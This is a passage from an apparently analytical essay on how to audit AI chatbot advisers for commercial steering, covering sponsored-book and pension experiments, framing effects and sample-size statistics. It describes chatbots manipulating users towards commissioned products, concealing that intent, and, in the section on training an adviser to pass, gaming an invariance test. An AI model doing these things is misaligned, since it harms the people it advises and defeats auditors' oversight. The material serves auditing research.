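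The book experiment also gives mixed evidence. The chatbot praised sponsored books and either added warnings about the others or described them flatly. People chose sponsored books more often in conversations where it did more of this. A reader who assumes that her adviser is impartial can sensibly conclude that a book with no warnings is the best one, just as listeners draw conclusions from "half full". In another version, people knew that the chatbot would promote some books and saw a "Sponsored" label on them, and 55.5% still chose one. The 5.7-point drop from the unlabelled version was not significant, but the data are compatible with a reduction of up to about 12 points, so the label may have helped.

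Salvi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say the warnings caused the choices, because the chatbot chose its tactics in response to each conversation. Sabour and colleagues came closer to testing tactics by giving the list to only some of the advisers, but the list made little difference. A better test would keep the recommendation the same and remove one tactic from a random half of the replies. If sales fall when the software removes a misleading comparison of fees, the tester has evidence that the comparison caused some of the sales.

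### An earlier experiment with a learned adversary

Before today's chatbots existed, researchers had shown that software could learn to steer people's choices. *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) used a game in which people repeatedly chose one of two squares and saw a smiling face if they won a small reward. A neural network first learned from the records of 484 earlier players to predict people's choices. A second program, the adversary, then practised on this network, earning a point each time the network chose a target square.

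The adversary had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square during the game, but the 157 new people who played against it chose the target square 70% of the time. It did this mainly by putting rewards on the other square when the player was unlikely to choose it, so that the player never saw them.

The two squares were assigned equal rewards, but the players did not experience them as equal. A player who saw the target give rewards more often had good reason to prefer it, so the result doesn't prove that she was biased. Dezfouli and colleagues leave the connection with known cognitive biases to later research. The adversary's success depended on a good model of people. In a simulation, an adversary trained against a standard learning algorithm got the network that imitated people to choose the target only 58% of the time.

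The same method can be used for better ends. In a game where a player lends money and a program decides how much to repay, one version of the program learned to maximise its own earnings and another learned to make the two sides' earnings more equal. Both influenced players as intended. A later paper, *Attractor Inversion*, proposes a way to audit systems for reward schedules that covertly steer users.

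Researchers could expose the adversary because they knew its target and had a figure to compare the choices with. Changing the colours of the squares would probably not have exposed it, because it could have hidden the rewards just as well behind other colours.

### Tests that look for the adviser's interest

The earlier proposal to switch a company's commission between bonds and shares at random applies this idea to advice. The result of this switched-interest test is

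S = (share choosing B when the adviser gains from B) − (share choosing B when the adviser gains from A).

In the example at the start of this section, suppose the company's chatbot pushes A just as hard when A pays the commission. Then S is 90 − 10 = 80 points. The charity's chatbot recommends B for its low fees whoever gets a commission, so S is 90 − 90 = 0. The two chatbots scored the same on the invariance test but differ by 80 points on this one. In the index fund experiment, S was about 53 points for the chatbot that didn't claim to represent anyone. With more than two options, the tester can compare the share choosing the favoured option with the share expected by chance. In the book experiment, the excess was 61.2 − 20, or about 41 points.

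The tester doesn't need to know which option is better. The test also needs only a quarter as many people as an estimate of D to detect a difference of the same size, because it compares two groups instead of four. The tester can measure the presentation effect without recruiting more people by randomising the wording for the same participants.

A large S doesn't show that a bias caused it, and S can be zero even when the adviser is harmful. For example, a chatbot trained to sell B may keep promoting B after the commission moves to A. In that case, the tester needs to switch the commission before training, which only the developer can do.

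A tester can use dominated options to catch this kind of fixed favouritism. Suppose the tester adds a copy of fund A that holds the same investments but charges a higher fee. No saver has a reason to prefer the copy, so a chatbot that recommends it gives bad advice whatever the saver wants from her pension. The tester must know which option is better, but doesn't need to know the saver's tastes. Greubel and colleagues propose a similar rule for companies. If two products offer the same benefits and one never pays more and sometimes pays less, an adviser shouldn't recommend that one unless the company can document something about the client that makes it the better choice. They also suggest looking into advice that leaves customers unusually dissatisfied. Investors in their study rated the chatbot's advice at 4.08 out of 5 when it promoted the better provider and 3.75 when it promoted the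 worse one, a difference too small to identify bad advice in a single conversation.

A chatbot could pass the dominance test and still steer people towards one of two defensible funds. An outsider who can't change a company's commissions could test for this by sending similar savers with the same question to chatbots run by two rival fund companies. If each chatbot moves people towards its own company's fund, at least one is probably steering. The chatbots may also differ in skill or in the information they have, so this is weaker evidence than switching the commercial incentive behind a single chatbot. Letting one saver consult both might also reveal facts that each had left out, though the more persuasive chatbot could still lead the saver to choose the worse fund.

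Another option is to ask savers again after a delay, without the adviser. A week after the conversation, they get a neutral sheet with the main facts about both funds and can switch for free. If most users of the company's chatbot go back to A while users of the charity's chatbot stay with B, the company's advice probably relied on something that the facts alone don't support. The sheet has to state the fees, or the charity's users might switch back only because they forgot them. A lasting choice isn't necessarily a good one, since savers may also keep a fund out of habit or because they still believe something false.

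Salvi and colleagues asked their participants again, but immediately, and after telling them which books were sponsored. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points among people whose chatbot had tried to persuade them, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. It fell by 3.2 points among people whose chatbot had only listed the sponsored book first, so much of the fall may have been annoyance at hearing about the sponsorship. Participants could also swap the book only for money, not for another book.

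| Test | What the tester changes | Must the tester know which option is better? | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched interest | Which option the adviser gains from | No | Favouritism that doesn't depend on who pays now |
| Dominated option | Adds an option that is worse for everyone | Yes, but not the person's tastes | Steering between two defensible options |
| Opposed advisers | Which company's adviser the person consults | No | Steering towards something that both companies gain from |
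| Delayed choice | Removes the adviser and asks again | No | Steering that leaves a lasting false belief |

### Training an adviser to pass

An invariance test can also make matters worse if developers train their chatbots to pass it. Suppose a company rewards its chatbot for the average percentage of savers who buy B, and deducts one point for every point of presentation effect. The chatbot could learn one of three policies:

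| Policy | Buy B, first wording | Buy B, second wording | Average sales | Presentation effect | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave choices as they are without advice | 40% | 60% | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| Amplify the wording that favours B | 50% | 90% | 70 | 40 | 30 |
| Push B on everyone | 90% | 90% | 90 | 0 | 90 |

The deduction does some good, because amplifying the wording no longer earns more than leaving choices alone. But pushing B on everyone now earns 60 points more than leaving choices alone, up from 40. The incentive to steer everyone is therefore stronger, and the invariance test no longer detects a problem. A developer might add the deduction in good faith and then see both sales and consistency improve.

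The book experiment suggests that hiding the signs of steering can sometimes make it less effective. When Salvi and colleagues told the chatbot to conceal its intent, the share of people who noticed any bias fell from 22.3% to 14.6%. The share choosing a sponsored book also fell, from 61.2% to 40.7%, so the excess over chance halved. The chatbot had cut back on personal appeals and warnings about other books, which had probably helped make it persuasive. By contrast, removing inconsistency may not reduce sales at all, because a seller who wants everyone to buy B doesn't need inconsistent advice.

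Adding S to the training target would only partly help. A chatbot could reduce S to zero by promoting B whatever it is told about commissions, which would suit a company that only wants to sell B. Tests with dominated options would reveal this if B were the worse fund for everyone, but not if it were just wrong for many savers. It would therefore be safer for an outside tester to choose the commissions and dominated options after training, and to keep them out of the next version's training data.

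## Personalised framing and effects that cancel in the average

An average presentation effect of zero may mean that the wording moves nobody, or that it moves some people towards an option and just as many away from it. An adviser that can tell the two groups apart can steer both, and a tester who looks only at the average will miss this.

Suppose half of all savers are trusting and half are sceptical. Trusting savers like the share fund better when they read about its years without a loss. Sceptical savers take that wording for a sales pitch, and find the fund more appealing when the adviser is frank about its losses. These percentages choose the share fund:

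| | Wording about losses | Wording about years without a loss | Presentation effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting savers | 40% | 60% | +20 points |
| Sceptical savers | 60% | 40% | −20 points |
| All savers | 50% | 50% | 0 points |

A chatbot that earns commission on shares can tell trusting savers about the good years and sceptical savers about the losses. Then 60% of each group buy shares. Each saver is 20 percentage points more likely to buy than under the other wording, and 10 points more likely than if a coin toss had picked the wording. If the tester varies only the wording of the question, and the chatbot still fits its reply to the saver, the presentation effect is zero both with and without advice, so D is also zero.

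Write δ for the change in one person's chance of choosing an option when the wording switches. An ordinary experiment estimates the average of δ, in which positive and negative values cancel. Compared with using the best single wording for everyone, an adviser that fits the wording to each person gains

(average of |δ| − |average of δ|) / 2.

For the savers in the table, the gain from fitting is (20 − 0) / 2 = 10 points. If 70% of savers were trusting, the average effect would be 8 points and the gain would fall to 6. With two wordings, personalisation would gain the seller nothing if all savers moved in the same direction, because the same wording would work best on everyone.

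Switching the commission to bonds would expose the steering, since the chatbot would swap the wordings and the proportion of savers buying the share fund would fall from 60% to 40%. But that test doesn't show whether the chatbot steered savers by fitting its wording to each one.

### What two choice shares can reveal

Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, work out what a tester can learn about people's preferences when each person sees only one of two presentations. They divide people into consistent choosers, who would pick the same option under both, and everyone else. Their main result needs four assumptions:

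- People's preferences do not depend on the presentation.
- Chance decides who sees which presentation.
- Consistent choosers prefer the option they pick.
- If a presentation changes anyone's choice, it does so in the direction it pushes, so nobody moves against it.

In their example, a company asks customers for permission to use their data. 40% give permission when they have to opt in, and 65% do when they have to opt out. Under the fourth assumption, the 40% who gave permission against the default would give it either way, and the 35% who refused against the default would refuse either way. So 75% choose consistently, and the other 25% follow the default.

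Write p₀ for the share choosing an option when the presentation pushes against it, and p₁ for the share when the presentation pushes towards it. Then

share of consistent choosers = p₀ + 1 − p₁

share of consistent choosers who prefer the option = p₀ / (p₀ + 1 − p₁).

With the company's figures, the second share is 0.40 / 0.75 = 53%. This result does not measure what the followers want, and depending on their preferences, between 40% and 65% of all customers would rather give permission.

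The fourth assumption matters a great deal. Some customers might resent the default and do the opposite, whatever it is. The table shows three groups of 100 customers who would all produce the same 40% and 65%:

| Always allow | Never allow | Follow the default | Move against the default | Consistent choosers who prefer to allow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 35 | 25 | 0 | 53% |
| 20 | 15 | 45 | 20 | 57% |
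| 5 | 0 | 60 | 35 | 100% |

The formula gives 53% for all three. It counts half of the people who move against the default as always allowing and half as never allowing, which pulls the estimate towards 50%. Without the fourth assumption, the data show only that between 5% and 100% of all customers prefer to give permission.

Goldin and Reck point out that a majority may choose an option under each presentation even though most people prefer the other option. Suppose that, of 100 people, 20 always choose A, 40 choose it only under one wording, and 40 choose it only under the other. Then 60% choose A under each wording. If the 80 people who switch all prefer B, only 20% prefer A.

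Opposite responses also make the formula give the wrong answer in the savers example. Among trusting savers, suppose 40% always buy shares, 40% never do and 20% buy them only after reading about the good years. The sceptical savers are the same except that their 20% buy shares only after reading about losses. So 80% of savers are consistent choosers, but the formula gives 100% because half of all savers buy shares under each wording.

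The chatbot's own logs are even more misleading. They show 60% of savers buying shares after each wording, so the formula implies that every saver is consistent and that 60% prefer shares. In fact, only half of the consistent choosers prefer shares, and the chatbot caused the extra 10 points. The logs break the second assumption as well as the fourth, because the chatbot chose which wording each saver saw. A tester who knew each saver's type and randomised the wording could apply the formula to the two types separately and get the right answer for both.

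Even when all four assumptions hold, consistent choosers may want different things from everyone else. In data on an employer's pension plan, Goldin and Reck found that employees' sensitivity to the default was strongly related to whether they wanted to be in the plan. They suggest comparing consistent and inconsistent choosers who are alike in other respects, such as education. They also propose making a random half of people easier to sway, for example by having them memorise a ten-digit number before choosing. This should change how many people follow the presentation without changing what anyone prefers.

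### Defaults that move different people

Two defaults can have the same average effect but influence different people. *Different defaults affect different groups differently* (de Bresser and Knoef, 2025) reports a Dutch survey experiment in which people could keep their pension contributions as they were, or suspend or double them for one, three or five years. Making a three-year suspension the default raised the share choosing it by 22 percentage points, and making a three-year doubling the default had an effect of about the same size. But the suspension default had the strongest effect on people with low incomes and high pension entitlements, while the doubling default affected patient people, people who don't procrastinate and, above all, impulsive people.

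These effects do not cancel, because each default made people more likely to choose it. But they show that an average is a poor guide to who is at risk. A tester whose sample contained few impulsive people could conclude that the doubling default was fairly harmless.

Fitting a default to a person can also help her. *The Effects of Nudging on Pension Savings Decisions* (Zijlstra, de Bresser and Knoef, 2020) reports that people choose a default just as often when it may not be appropriate for them, and concludes that providers need to match defaults to the right groups. A pension company could use the same data about a saver to pick the default that suits her or the one she is least likely to resist. The tester therefore has to find out which of these the company is doing.

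### Experiments with personalised AI messages

Three experiments from 2026 are often relevant to claims about personalised AI, but none compares a message tailored to the recipient with the same kind of message tailored to someone else.

*LLM-generated personalized nudges for improving pro-environmental behavior* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a five-week field trial with 233 students in university dormitories in Beijing. Every week, a chatbot sent one group a text report on their electricity and hot water use, and another group the same report as an image. A third group got the image plus suggestions that a language model wrote based on their profile, recent use and earlier exchanges. The third group cut its electricity use by 32.4% from its pre-trial level, compared with 14.1% for the text group and 16.0% for the image group. The differences for hot water were smaller and could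 be due to chance.

The trial measured actual consumption over several weeks, which is rare in this field. But the comparison groups got no suggestions, so a good generic list of tips might have worked just as well. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they tested a package and cannot tell which part mattered. The suggestions also gave people new information, so the trial doesn't test invariance.

They also looked for differences between residents. Statistical models predicted that the personalised messages had reduced consumption for 76.7% of people. Noise in the predictions would put some people in the other 23.3% even if the messages had reduced everyone's consumption. In another analysis, they sorted residents by how their electricity use changed and classed 6.5% of the personalised group as "adverse responders", compared with 13.0% and 16.3% of the other groups. Those percentages correspond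 to only 3, 6 and 7 people.

Halimeh, Jannach and Müller (2026), in *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations*, did assign the wording at random. Their 529 participants stated what they wanted from an instant coffee or a hotel, then chose from four recommendations, two of which had an environmental credential such as recyclable packaging. A language model explained how each product matched the person's preferences. These percentages chose a product with a credential:

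| Explanation | Share choosing a product with a credential |
|---|---|
| No mention of the credential | 51% |
| Credential stated plainly | 54% |
| Credential described by its benefits | 69% |
| Credential plus a statement that similar customers had chosen the product for it | 67% |

The experiment assigned explanations at random, so it isolates the effect of explanation type. It doesn't test tailoring explanations to individuals, because it didn't give each person the type most likely to work on them. The facts also weren't entirely constant, since the plain version doesn't say what other customers chose, and that may be a good reason to pick a product.

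The similar results for benefits (69%) and other customers (67%) raise the same question as the Dutch defaults. These explanations raised the share by 18 and 16 points from the 51% seen when the credential wasn't mentioned. An adviser that chose between them for each person could reach about 69% if both moved the same people, or 51 + 18 + 16 = 85% if they moved entirely different people. The averages are consistent with both possibilities. So when an adviser has several ways of pushing people towards the same option, choosing among them for each person can persuade more people than using the best one for everyone, even if nobody moves in the opposite direction.

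*Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) comes closest of the three to testing AI advice. In its experiment, 240 people ranked three drug companies as investments, talked to a chatbot that argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned to it, and then ranked the companies again. For half of the participants, the chatbot tied its arguments to their job, income, household, values and other personal details. Separately, it adapted its style to the personality of half of the participants. The evidence and the order of the arguments stayed the same.

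When the chatbot tied its arguments to people's circumstances, 59.2% of them changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% when it did not. The personalised group's rankings moved by 0.70 places more in total but ended up only 0.50 places closer to the chatbot's, so some of the extra movement was not towards the chatbot's ranking. People did not rate the personalised chatbot as detectably more correct or trustworthy. The personal arguments also did not detectably change how likely people said they were to invest, which suggests that some people may only have reordered companies they liked about equally.

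This experiment compared using a profile with not using one. People may have responded because the arguments suited their values, or just because the chatbot kept mentioning their lives. Giving some participants arguments chosen for another person would have helped separate these explanations.

Earlier evidence on fitting messages to individuals is mixed. According to Rahman and colleagues, people rated political adverts matched to their personality as more persuasive than mismatched ones, though these ratings don't show that the adverts changed anyone's choices. They also cite work in which political messages that AI had written from people's demographic and political profiles were no more persuasive than untargeted ones. One possible explanation is that the same message works best on nearly everyone. Another is that the AI is bad at predicting which message will persuade which person.

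### Separating the fit from the wording

The obvious design gives some people the wording that should work on them and others the wording that should not. This matched and mismatched comparison can find an effect even when there is nothing to fit. The table uses the trusting and sceptical savers again, in different proportions, and shows the percentage who buy shares:

| Savers who are trusting | Wording fitted to the saver | Wording fitted to a random other saver | Wording chosen to work badly |
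|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 50% | 40% |
| 70% | 60% | 52% | 40% |
| 100% | 60% | 60% | 40% |

In the last row, all savers respond best to the wording about good years, so the chatbot has no reason to vary the wording between them. Matched wording still beats mismatched wording by 20 points, but only because the mismatched group got the weaker wording. Comparing matched wording with wording chosen by coin toss would produce a smaller gap for the same reason, since half of the savers would get the weaker wording.

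A test avoids this problem if it compares savers who read wording fitted to them with savers who read wording fitted to another saver chosen at random. Both groups then read the same mix of wordings, and only the fit differs. The gap between the groups is 10 points when half of the savers are trusting, 8 when 70% are, and zero when all are.

Detecting the 10-point gap takes about 780 people by the usual sample-size formula. A real chatbot will sometimes misjudge people. If it identifies a saver's type correctly 70% of the time, its fitted wording leads 54% to buy shares. The gap shrinks to 4 points, and detecting it takes about 4,900 people. A small study that finds no benefit from fitting is therefore weak evidence that there is none.

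Swapping messages between people works poorly when the messages mention personal facts. A nurse who is told what a ranking means for her career as an electrician will assume the software made a mistake. In an experiment like the one by Rahman and colleagues, the tester could keep the nurse's own job and income in the message and swap only the values that determine which arguments the chatbot stresses. Both groups would then read true statements about themselves.

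### Replaying a question with another profile

A tester can also check whether a chatbot adapts its wording to the user without recruiting participants. She sends it the same question many times, changing only the user's profile, and counts how often each wording appears. She also needs to repeat the question with the profile unchanged, to see how much the replies vary anyway.

Changing the commission at the same time helps to show what the chatbot is fitting its wording to. Suppose these percentages of replies describe the share fund by its years without a loss:

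| | Shares pay the commission | Bonds pay the commission |
|---|---|---|
| Profile of a trusting saver | 80% | 20% |
| Profile of a sceptical saver | 20% | 80% |

A chatbot that adapted its wording only to help each saver understand the fund would produce the same percentages in both columns. This chatbot uses whichever wording favours the fund that pays. Averaged over the two profiles, it mentions the good years in 50% of replies under both arrangements, so a tester who didn't vary the profile could miss the pattern. Fifty replies per cell would clearly show differences this large.

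Replay shows what the chatbot writes and to whom, but not whether the wording affects people's choices. The tester can measure that by giving the replies to real people in the swapped design.

The method is easy when the tester controls the software. The chatbot built by Rahman and colleagues keeps the user's circumstances in a separate part of its instructions, so a tester could replace that part and leave the rest alone. Commercial chatbots may store much more. Rahman and colleagues note that in June 2026 ChatGPT introduced a feature that lets people connect their financial accounts and save "financial memories". An outsider cannot see everything these systems have stored or inferred about a user. The systems may also change over time. In the Beijing trial, the software updated its summary of each resident every week, so replaying the last message would require the records from every earlier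 week and the same version of the model.

Such logs contain people's debts, illnesses and family problems. Removing a name offers little protection if the conversation mentions a rare disease and a small town. Someone who agreed to get advice may not have agreed to let a researcher rerun her history through the model with her diagnosis changed.

The tester can avoid much of this by inventing users and building up their histories on test accounts, though invented users may not resemble the chatbot's usual users. The company could also run the replays on its own computers, following the tester's instructions, and release only the counts. An independent inspector would then need to check that the company used the same model and settings as it does for customers. Volunteers could donate their logs, but people willing to share them may be less vulnerable than those who aren't.

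### Finding groups without being fooled by chance

Opposite effects are easy to find if the tester knows in advance which people should move in which direction. Effects of +20 and −20 points differ by 40 points, and detecting that difference takes only about 200 people. Detecting the difference between effects of +5 and −5 points takes about 3,100. Testing whether advice changes the gap between two groups by 10 points takes about 12,500, because the test compares eight cells.

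Even quite large experiments can be too small to compare subgroups. Rahman and colleagues had 152 participants with less investment experience and 88 with more, and their exploratory results suggest that the less experienced were easier to sway. But by the same kind of calculation, the study could reliably detect a difference in personalisation's effect between the two groups only if that difference was at least 38 points.

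A tester usually doesn't know which groups to look at, so she might compare savers by age, sex, income, education, personality and a dozen other traits. If wording affects none of the groups and she runs 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

Rahman and colleagues ran 39 tests to check that the randomly assigned groups had been alike before the conversations. Four differences were significant at the 5% level by chance alone, since the chatbot could not have caused any of them.

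The tester can correct for the number of tests with the Holm method, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one less than that number, and so on. For example, adapting the chatbot's style seemed to make people more likely to change their ranking (p = 0.044), but this was one of eight results on decisions, and the corrected p-value was 0.351. Corrections also make real effects harder to detect. With 20 tests, requiring a p-value below 0.0025 for each means recruiting about 90% more people.

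A better approach is to preregister a few subgroups and the expected direction of each effect, which means publishing them before collecting the data. For example, the tester might predict that sceptical savers will buy fewer shares after reading about the good years. The data could prove this prediction wrong, but without a prediction the tester could find some group that moved the wrong way in almost any dataset. The tester has to measure scepticism before anyone reads the advice, because the advice could make people more sceptical.

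When the tester has no good theory of who will move in which direction, she can split the sample at random and search one half for a rule that predicts this, using any method, including machine learning. She writes the rule down, then applies it to the other half and measures the presentation effect in each predicted group.

The tester needs the other half because the search tends to pick groups in which chance exaggerated the effect. Suppose that wording affects nobody and the search covers 20 groups of 100 people, with 50 reading each wording. By chance alone, the largest apparent effect towards shares will be about 19 points on average, but the expected effect among new people from the same group is zero. A real effect will usually look smaller among new people too. The tester can then swap the roles of the halves and combine the results, so that everyone's answers contribute to both the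 search and the test.

Splitting the sample leaves only half of it for each test. It can also miss people who move in opposite directions if the tester never measured what distinguishes them. In the savers example, a tester who recorded age and income but not scepticism would find no pattern.

Asking the same people about both wordings doesn't require knowing the groups. Suppose 1,000 savers answer each wording twice, and everyone slips on 10% of answers. As in the first table, 100 savers really prefer shares only under the wording about good years, and another 100 only under the wording about losses:

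| Answers from 1,000 savers | Nobody's preference depends on the wording | 200 savers' preferences do, in opposite directions |
|---|---|---|
| Share choosing shares under one wording minus the other | 0 points | 0 points |
| Shares twice after the good years, bonds twice after the losses | 8 | 72 |
| Bonds twice after the good years, shares twice after the losses | 8 | 72 |

The average effect is zero in both columns, but the number of people who switch cleanly rises from about 16 to about 144. The test measures the two directions separately, so it also checks the assumption that nobody moves against the presentation. Goldin and Reck caution that the order in which people see the presentations may affect their choices, which is another reason to randomise that order.
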